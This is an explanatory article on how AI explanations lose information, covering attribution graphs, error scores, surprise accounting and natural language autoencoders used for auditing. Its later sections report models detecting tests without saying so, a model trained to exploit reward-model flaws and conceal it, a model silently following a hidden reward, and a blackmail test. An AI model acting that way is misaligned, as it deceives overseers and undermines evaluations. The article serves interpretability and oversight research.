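# Overseeing AI explanations that admit they are incomplete or approximate

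## What an explanation loses and how a system can say so

An AI system's explanation describes, in words, numbers or a diagram, how the system reached an output. Banks, regulators, engineers and safety researchers use these explanations to decide whether to trust a system. An explanation is nearly always far shorter than the process it describes. A large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations for every word it produces, but its explanation may be only two sentences long. Some systems and methods now attach a notice that the explanation is incomplete or approximate. How useful this notice is depends on what the explanation leaves out and whether the source of the notice could detect the omission.

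Suppose a loan officer asks a bank's AI system why it refused an application. The system replies that the applicant's income and repayment record counted in favour and an existing debt counted against, but that this is a simplification because some smaller factors also played a part. The officer must now decide whether to let the refusal stand without knowing whether those smaller factors were negligible or the whole reason for it, because the system's candid-sounding admission leaves that out.

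The loan officer is an *overseer*, meaning a person, organisation or monitoring model that uses an explanation to decide whether to trust, correct or stop an AI system. The *full record* is the more detailed material the explanation came from. For the loan system, that might be a list of every factor and its weight. For a language model, it might be the activations (the numbers its internal units take on as it runs) or a reasoning trace (the text in which the model works through a problem before answering). For a summary, it is the source document. An explanation is *lossy* if nobody could recover the full record from it. The reply to the loan officer is lossy, as is almost any explanation a person would be willing to read.

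### Omission, concept mismatch and confabulation

An *omission* is something in the full record that the explanation leaves out, like the smaller factors in the loan reply.

*Concept mismatch* arises when the system uses a distinction for which the reader has no concept, so the explanation substitutes the nearest concept the reader does have. Suppose the loan system has found a pattern in the timing of small withdrawals that predicts default, and loan officers have no name for it. The explanation might call it "irregular spending" for lack of a closer phrase. The officer would then judge the refusal by what that phrase ordinarily means, although the pattern may cover quite different people.

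A *confabulation* is a specific claim that the full record does not support. The reply would have contained one if it had cited a missed payment that played no part in the system's calculation. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, makes a similar distinction for models in general, calling a model incomplete if it lacks some feature of the thing it represents and incorrect if it represents that feature as absent. The distinction matters in practice because more detail repairs an omission, but asking a confabulating system for more detail may only produce more false claims.

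The way language models produce explanations can lead them to confabulate. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs a further computation that starts from the answer already given. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this computation uses the internal representation that drove the decision. It could build a plausible story from the answer alone. Transcripts cannot show whether it did. If an experimenter changes an answer by a known manipulation and the explanation never mentions it, the explaining computation may have ignored the manipulated feature or used it without naming it.

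*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) examined models' accounts of what change to the input would have altered their decision. Such an account should be valid (the change really does flip the decision) and minimal (no smaller change would do), but the models achieved one at the expense of the other. They tended to offer changes that were only trivially valid, and at worst their accounts were misleading. They did not spontaneously try to predict their own behaviour, and prompting them to do so brought no significant improvement.

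### Fidelity

*Fidelity* is how well an explanation matches what the system actually did, as distinct from how convincing it sounds. The research literature mostly calls it faithfulness and contrasts it with plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains another component's decisions. Its training rewards text that resembles what people write, and nothing in that training ties the text to the other component's reasoning. (Some authors also use "faithfulness" for the match between an output and the user's input, a different property that, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers often confuse with this one.)

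Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they measure fidelity by proxy. One proxy is whether an explanation helps people predict the system's behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants see a model's yes-or-no answer to a starter question, guess its answer to a follow-up question and rate their confidence. In a second phase, they also see the model's explanation. Their guesses should improve if the explanation carries real information about the model. Other proxies rest on different assumptions, so a fidelity score means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these differences can make conclusions about faithfulness vary across tasks and models.

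### Built-in, measured and judged flags

A *loss flag* is any signal, sent with an explanation, that the explanation is incomplete or approximate. A flag's usefulness depends a good deal on its source.

A *built-in flag* is a fixed label on the method. The bank could print "shows the three largest factors only" under every explanation it issues. The label would always be true, but applicants couldn't learn from it whether the missing factors were trivial or decisive in their own case.

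A *measured flag* is based on a computed score, such as "these factors account for 91% of the total". The score varies from case to case, and computing it requires access to the full record.

A *judged flag* comes from the model's own assessment, like the loan system's remark that it had simplified. A model could in principle point out the one omission that matters to this reader, which a fixed label cannot do. But the flag is also a self-explanation, so the doubt that *What Would Falsify It?* raises about those applies here too. If a model cannot reliably identify why it refused the loan, it is unlikely to estimate well how much its explanation leaves out.

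*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes a design that combines several flags. Engineers keep a simple explanatory model alongside the complex production model and state the simple model's scope and assumptions, which amounts to a built-in flag. They also check whether the two models' predictions within that scope disagree by more than a limit set in advance, and they disclose the cases where the simple model is unreliable. The design calls for checking boundary cases in particular, which is sensible because two models can agree on 99% of loan applications and still disagree on most of those near the approval line.

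### Why some loss is unavoidable

Sarkar argues that an explanation of a given form must compress more as the model it explains grows. Studies have repeatedly found that too much information overwhelms people and defeats the purpose of an explanation, which limits how much it can contain. That limit stays roughly the same as models grow. The compression is lossy because anything short of a complete listing of parameters and activations leaves out part of what went into the prediction.

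Parameter counts probably overstate how much an explanation loses, though. Sarkar mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that could match its performance. If that is right, many of the parameters an explanation leaves out contribute little. He also observes that physicists model fluids well while ignoring individual particles. Similarly, an employee who says "my bus was cancelled" explains being late while leaving out nearly everything else about the morning. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) describes a tension between completeness and comprehensibility, with comprehensibility judged by the intended audience.

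An explanation that is substantially simpler than the model it explains must give a different output from the model for at least one input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves this by treating an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and measuring a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If the explanation matched the model on every input, its shorter program would also compute the model, which contradicts the assumption that the model's shortest program is substantially longer. This is a weak result, because that one input might never occur in practice. Rao therefore separates expected error, an average over the inputs that occur in practice, from worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input. He also shows that an explanation that only has to hold in one region can be far simpler than one that must hold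 everywhere.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a more ambitious theorem that includes the system's performance. They showed that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all hold together, using a mathematical stand-in for each condition.

- **Environment.** Inputs $X$ and correct outputs $Y$ come from some probability distribution. Its complexity is the average of $C(Y \mid X)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $Y$ when given $X$.
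- **Performance.** The AI gives output $y$ the probability $Q(y \mid x)$. Its average loss is $\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y \mid X)]$, which is small when the AI gives high probability to the correct outputs.
- **Complete faithfulness.** The explanation $e_x$ is a string from which a fixed program can compute all of the AI's output probabilities for input $x$, to any precision.
- **Interpretability.** Only length counts. A short explanation may still be unreadable, but an enormously long one is certainly no use to a person, so a proof that excludes short explanations also excludes interpretable ones.

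The theorem is then an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y \mid X)] + \mathbb{E}\big[L|e_X| + 2\log(L|e_X|+1)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)] + c$$

Here $|e_X|$ is the length of the explanation in characters, $L$ is the maximum number of code symbols used to encode one character, and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the AI or the data. If the environment is complex, the right-hand side is large. If performance is also good, the loss on the left is small, so the explanation has to be long enough to make up the difference.

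The proof builds a program out of the explanation. For any input $x$, a completely faithful explanation yields the AI's output probabilities. Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, a standard technique, turns these probabilities into code words, with short ones for likely outputs. The code word for an output $y$ needs at most $-\log Q(y \mid x) + 4$ symbols. Joining the decoder, the explanation and the code word end to end gives a program that prints $y$ when given $x$, so its length is at least $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest such program. The decoder's length is fixed and is included in the constant $c$. The logarithmic term accounts for marking where the explanation stops. Averaging over inputs and outputs gives the inequality.

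Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume incomplete faithfulness everywhere, but the inequality supports a narrower claim. A program can always print an answer verbatim, so $C(y \mid x)$ never exceeds the length of the answer by more than a constant. The bound is therefore trivial for a yes-or-no loan decision, and for a single chat reply it cannot require an explanation much longer than the reply. It matters more when outputs are long, as with images, or when the explanation must also cover internal states, which Suzuki and Wang allow for by appending those states to the output. It also matters for explanations of a whole model, because one can bundle a million questions into a single long input. If a model correctly answers a million unrelated factual questions, a complete explanation of it must contain those million facts in some form.

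The paper itself states other limits. Nobody can compute the complexity term in practice, and the claim that real environments are complex in this sense remains a hypothesis. The paper's support for it is that text generation performed poorly until very large models arrived. The theorem also covers only complete faithfulness, so it doesn't show how close to completely faithful a short explanation could be.

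For any model whose weights are public, the code and the weights are a complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang calculate how long it would take to read them. A person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, takes in about 4 billion bits a year. A small model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, contains 28 billion bits, which would take seven years to read at that rate.

Two of the leading research groups have stopped making a full account of how neural networks work their main goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term agenda of fully understanding the networks' mechanisms. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" by Google DeepMind's team. Neither decision is evidence that a full account is impossible.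 Lindsey's stated reasons include the need to catch and investigate misbehaviour in present-day models.

### Choosing what counts as error

If some loss is certain, an overseer would like to know how much a given length has to cost. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, answers that question for compression in general:

$$R(D) \;=\; \min_{p(\hat{x} \mid x)\,:\; \mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

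$X$ is the full record and $\hat{X}$ is what the reader reconstructs from the explanation. The function $d$ sets the penalty for each difference between them, and $I(X;\hat{X})$ is the number of bits the reconstruction carries about the record. The minimum runs over every way of producing reconstructions whose expected penalty is at most $D$. So $R(D)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest description that keeps the expected penalty within $D$.

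The theory does not supply $d$, so somebody has to choose it, and *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (2026) notes that the choice can depend on the task. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) defines a summary's error as the percentage of questions about the document that the summary leaves unanswered. One can then plot this error against the summary's length. The measure is sensible, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the questions, because the error measure determines which information gets priority when space is short. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) makes the same point about communication generally.

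Making an explanation easier to read can also make it longer or less accurate. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into simpler features, ideally with one meaning each. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that compactness, accurate reconstruction and single-meaning features cannot all be optimised together. At a fixed level of error, features that come closer to having a single meaning need a longer description. The shortest adequate explanation may therefore be one that a person cannot follow.

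### When an omission is material

The loan case shows how much the choice of error measure matters. Suppose the system adds up contributions and approves any application that scores at least 5.5. Income contributes +5, the repayment record +3 and existing debt −2. Five other factors, which the explanation does not name, contribute −0.2 each. The named factors sum to 6, which implies approval, but the true score is 5, so the system refuses the application.

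| Error measure | Result for the three-factor explanation |
|---|---|
| Share of total absolute contribution covered | 10 of 11, or 91% |
| Share of total squared contribution covered | 38 of 38.2, or 99.5% |
| Error in the implied score | 1 point, or 20% of the true score |
| Implied decision | Approve, when the system refused |

Every figure in the table is correct, and a bank that wanted a reassuring flag could truthfully print 99.5%. But when the officer checks whether the refusal follows from the system's own scoring, they would conclude that it does not and might overturn the refusal.

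An omission is *material* if the overseer would have decided differently had the explanation included what was left out. Researchers disagree about whether approximate explanations are acceptable at all in high-stakes decisions, but an overseer who does use one needs to know about material omissions first. The size of a factor's contribution is a poor guide to whether omitting it is material. None of the five unnamed factors is material alone, since adding any one of them to the explanation lowers the implied score only to 5.8, which is still an approval. Adding two lowers it to 5.6, and adding three lowers it to 5.4, at which point the refusal makes sense. A rule that automatically drops every contribution below 0.5 would discard all five, although each omission is defensible on its own.

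Whether an omission is material also depends on the overseer's question. An auditor checking only whether the bank counted existing debt loses nothing by the omission. The officer needs to compare the total size of the omitted factors, here 1 point, with the distance from the implied score to the approval line, here half a point. If the omitted factors had totalled less than half a point, no combination of them could have reversed the result, and the bank could have told the officer so without naming them.

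## Diagrams of a model's computation that include an error term

The bank in the loan example could total its omitted factors because its system added up each factor's contribution. A language model's computation isn't already divided into factors, so researchers have to identify them before they can measure what an explanation omits. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a way to do this for one output at a time. Their *attribution graph* is a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to the model's next word, with separate nodes for whatever the method failed to reproduce. In the terms used above, the graph carries a measured flag. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, mostly using an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it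 to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

### Building a more readable replacement

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Most layers have two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each position using a large set of artificial neurons. These neurons are hard to interpret because a typical one responds to several unrelated things.

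Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to produce the same MLP outputs from different units, which they call features. The training penalised inaccurate outputs and having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a mention of Texas.

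Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For the research model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. But the attention layers ran as usual, so the transcoder's errors and their knock-on effects must explain the mismatches on the other half. The errors were probably larger in Haiku, where the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% in the research model.

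To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's at every layer and token position. They add these differences back as fixed quantities, called *error nodes*. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the scaling factors from its normalisation steps.

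The corrected version reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, but this is no evidence that the explanation is right. A useless transcoder, corrected in the same way, would match just as well, because the error nodes would supply everything it failed to reproduce.

### Tracing one prompt

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. Because attention and normalisation are fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear:

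$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target $t$. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so each feature has an additive breakdown like the loan system's, with the error's contribution as one entry.

Given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku completes it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in Haiku itself by suppressing the Texas features and activating California ones, and Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This test is much better evidence about Haiku than the graph alone, because the graph describes the replacement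 model.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this is hard to quantify. The published cases come from these successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When a graph is unhelpful, a researcher can move on to another prompt, but an overseer usually has to explain the particular decision the model made.

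### Scoring the gap

Two scores summarise how much of a graph runs through features rather than errors. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge and scaling the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the scaled edges along it. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of scaled edges, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

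where $I$ is the identity matrix. A node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output.

The *completeness score* is the share of each node's immediate inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than errors, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence. The *replacement score* is the share of paths traced back from the output that end at a prompt token rather than an error node. Every path ends at one or the other because error nodes, like prompt tokens, have no inputs.

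Suppose a graph is a single chain of five links from a token to the output, and each node after the first gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error node. The graph's completeness score is 0.90, but its replacement score is $0.9^5$, or 0.59, because the 10% loss compounds over the five links.

Published graphs show the same divergence. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on one prompt about patent examiners. More recently, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved the training of cross-layer transcoders and averaged the scores over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, an openly available model.

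| Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Five-link chain with 10% error at each link | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Patent prompt, cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Patent prompt, separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, average of 100 prompts | 0.90 | 0.62 |

In the Qwen graphs, 38% of the influence on the output, traced back to its source, starts at nodes nobody can interpret. A reader told only that the graphs are 90% complete would reasonably assume that just a tenth of the explanation is missing.

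Making transcoders larger reduces their error slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance in MLP outputs by about 11%. If that trend continued well beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 76 times as many features. The error also varies by layer. When every layer could use the same number of active features, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers but above 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. Their improved method lowered it in those middle layers by less than two percentage points. Abstract features tend to appear from the middle layers onward, so reconstruction is worst near the start of the layers where an overseer would most want detail.

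### An error node gives the place but not the content

Haiku answers B when asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original graph traces this output directly back to features on the "B" option. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model does that through attention, and the method copied the attention patterns without explaining them.

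Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recovered much of the missing step. Before a final normalisation, the score that determines how much one position attends to another is $x_q^\top W x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the model's internal states at the two positions and $W$ is a matrix belonging to one attention head (a unit within the attention layer). The researchers wrote each state as a sum of features, a constant and an error, then multiplied out the expression to get a list of pairwise contributions to the score. For the war question, the list showed that heads attended to option B because of "correct answer" features on its tokens. The researchers could shift the model's answer by suppressing those features on B and adding them to another option.

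They then traced the "correct answer" features. These appeared to draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war, on the same tokens, and on features for the end of World War II, on tokens in the question. The trace stops there because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens. An overseer can tell that the gap lies between the question and option B, at the step that would show how the model connected the event to the date. The graph doesn't show whether the hidden part is recall of a fact or some cruder cue.

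Sometimes a diagram contains too many error nodes to explain the model's behavior. Haiku refused a harmful request whose letters had been deliberately scrambled, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. They attributed the errors to the prompt being unlike the transcoder's usual inputs. This is a problem for oversight because unusual inputs are often the ones that need explaining.

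The size of the error can still serve as a warning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) includes the influence of error nodes among the inputs to a classifier that checks a model's reasoning. Anyone with a suitable open model and transcoder can compute the error nodes using *circuit-tracer*, a free tool. The content of the error is harder to understand. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that newer methods have made no progress in understanding the error term, which may be irreducible.

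The two scores also cannot show whether an omission is material. They ignore signs, so two large errors that cancel each other out count as much as two that add together.

### Losses that no error node records

The original graph for the war question could have failed to explain the answer even with no error nodes, because copied attention patterns count as part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this made the graphs "essentially useless". Kamath and colleagues addressed the problem by replacing the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at each layer, but the effects passing through the MLPs are then no longer linear. Their method also cannot automatically find why a head ignored the other positions.

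Other groups have worked on the same gap. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) breaks the attention computation into a few readable components. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers a Fudan University team's graphs, which have nodes for attention alongside the MLP features.

A graph can also show the wrong mechanism even when it reproduces every number. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by comparing the effects of matching changes inside the original model and its corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In one example about Copenhagen, the graph made with separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing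 each other, while the cross-layer version reduced this interaction to a few early features. If the original model does contain that interaction, the simpler graph is wrong and no error node marks the mistake.

A transcoder's features may partly reflect the training run that produced them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, retrained transcoders from a different random start and looked for features that reappeared. Those with a close match accounted for 30% of feature activations in the smallest transcoder they compared and 14% in the largest. They also built MLP replacements from a model's own most active neurons, plus a small trained correction. These reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did but came closer to the original model's output probabilities. Some of what a transcoder reproduces therefore seems to have little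 effect on the model's behaviour, so a smaller reconstruction error does not guarantee a better explanation.

The graph also leaves out inactive features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and other features suppress them when the model recognises the subject. Explaining a made-up answer may require knowing why the "can't answer" features stayed off.

People then simplify the graph by hand. They prune nodes with little influence, label the remaining features by looking at text that activates them, and group similar features into boxes. The scores can account for pruning by treating the removed nodes as errors, but they don't measure whether the labels are correct. On two-digit addition, the researchers could test a feature on every possible problem, and they found that they had mislabelled many. For example, they had labelled a feature as representing sums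 ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Their label also covers 7 + 8, so this is a concept mismatch. Few subjects are as easy to check exhaustively as addition, and such errors are probably more common in features about subjects like refusals.

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their hand-drawn summary diagrams, because these often omit necessary but dull steps. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since automated the grouping and labelling, and it calculates both scores using only the grouped features. The scores therefore apply to the diagram people read, but they do not measure whether its labels are right.

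### Charging an explanation for its own complexity

The completeness score always favours a bigger graph. For one prompt about an acronym, graphs with 27, 55 and 236 nodes scored 0.58, 0.70 and 0.87 respectively. The score does not show when the extra nodes stop being worth reading.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a measure that counts both costs. Hilton (2024) describes this *surprise accounting* in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*:

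$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}$$

Both terms are in bits. The first is the explanation's length, measured by the free choices it had to get right, not its number of words. Each two-way choice adds one bit. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks. An outcome with probability $p$ contributes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a coin flip contributes one bit and a certainty contributes none.

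Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. There are $2^8 = 256$ possible combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as the result of a coin flip, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

One can then notice that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to specify because the gate might have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is $256 \times \log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 106.25 bits. Two further patterns, one in the placement of the NOT gates and one in the pairing of ANDs with ORs, make the bottom half of the circuit the exact negation of the top half. One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE.

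| What the explanation includes | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pairing of ANDs with ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row adds 15 bits of explanation and reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the next observation depends on it. Someone who added details one at a time and stopped when the total levelled off would miss the full explanation. A table listing all 256 outputs would do worse. It would leave no surprise, but the table itself would take 256 bits, so the total would be no lower than with no explanation at all.

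Unlike error nodes, surprise accounting doesn't show where an explanation is incomplete, because it gives the remaining surprise as one figure for the whole behaviour, without tying it to a layer or token. The figure also depends on which alternatives are considered possible. For example, the OR gate would have added two bits if four kinds of gate had been equally likely. The calculation also assumes that everything not yet explained is random, which could be disproved by finding more structure.

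The measure is much harder to apply to a real neural network than to a circuit of this size. In 2024 ARC was still designing algorithms to search for low-surprise explanations while a network trained. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on related research, the team has since turned to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

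## Model activations translated into text, with a reconstruction score

People have to label the features in an attribution graph before anyone can read it, and those labels can be wrong. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that produces English directly, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from that description, and they call the pair a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA. The distance between the rebuilt activation and the original measures how much of the activation the second model can recover from the text, but not whether the text is true.

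### Training two models on one error

The first model, the *verbaliser*, begins as a copy of the model under study. The researchers insert an activation from one layer and one token into the verbaliser's prompt where a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second model, the *reconstructor*, is a copy with its later layers removed. It reads those paragraphs and outputs an activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error and leaves the model under study alone:

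$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the text that the verbaliser $\mathrm{AV}$ writes about it, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

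The denominator is the error from ignoring the text and always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. An NLA with the same error scores 0, and one with no error scores 1.

The loss does not require readable text, and verbalisers that started as plain copies wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets cut off at random points and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cutoff. These descriptions are mostly summaries of the snippet. The researchers first trained both copies on them, which typically brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for text that helped the reconstructor and penalised it for drifting too far from its initial style. The FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6–0.8 in the NLAs they evaluated.

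An FVE of 0.7 means that 30% of the variance is missing from the reconstruction. The error nodes in an attribution graph at least show where the missing part is, but the FVE gives only its total size.

### Evidence that the text carries real information

If an explanation had nothing to do with the model's computation, editing it should not give the researchers a predictable way to change the model's behaviour. They tested this on a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 completes it with "rabbit", and the NLA text at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed rabbits to mice in the text (along with "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese), passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference $\Delta$. They then added it to the model's activation at that point:

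$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h\rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

At a high enough strength $\alpha$, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning.

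The mouse edit may simply have promoted the word "mouse". A second test avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula rewarding even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers were penalised. Steering with the resulting difference produced more odd answers than steering in a random direction. However, the setup is fragile, and the behaviour did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

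Evidence from outside the NLA supports other case studies. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text suggested the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

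### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety testers want to know whether a model detects that it is being tested, because it might behave better during a test than in real use. Nobody can observe this directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should make detection more or less likely. They took the explanations for 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model judged that any explanation referred to a test.

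They first compared evaluations with ordinary use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, gives rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% on ordinary conversations.

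Next, they steered the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The measure rose when they steered towards it and fell when they steered away, on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed level on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

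*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Šekrst and Geld (2026), accepts that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that represented artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same manipulations, so the results do not show that the verbaliser is right to describe it as a belief about being tested. Formatting is a less convincing explanation of the steering result, because steering changes the activations, not the prompt. Still, the researchers obtained the steering direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that did not, so it may represent the topic of testing without any belief that a test is under way.

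The measure also misses cases. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA measure was lower than the rate of these remarks. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, and even the explanations for tokens next to a remark did not mention a test. An overseer therefore shouldn't treat explanations that don't mention a test as evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

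### Finding a planted motive

The auditing benchmark has a known answer because researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model (the system that scores answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had been trained on claims that reward models favour chocolate. An AI agent had to find the common cause of dozens of such quirks.

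Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to produce one of the quirks and found NLA text describing it as a known reward-model bias.

This is a large relative improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual quirks but not the reward model that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

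### False claims in the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied confabulation. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations into separate claims and check each one against the text. About 64% of claims about the text's theme matched the text, compared with 28% of claims naming a particular entity and 24% of claims about specific details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text's subject. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that isn't in the passage.

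Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The researchers recommend reading the explanations for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

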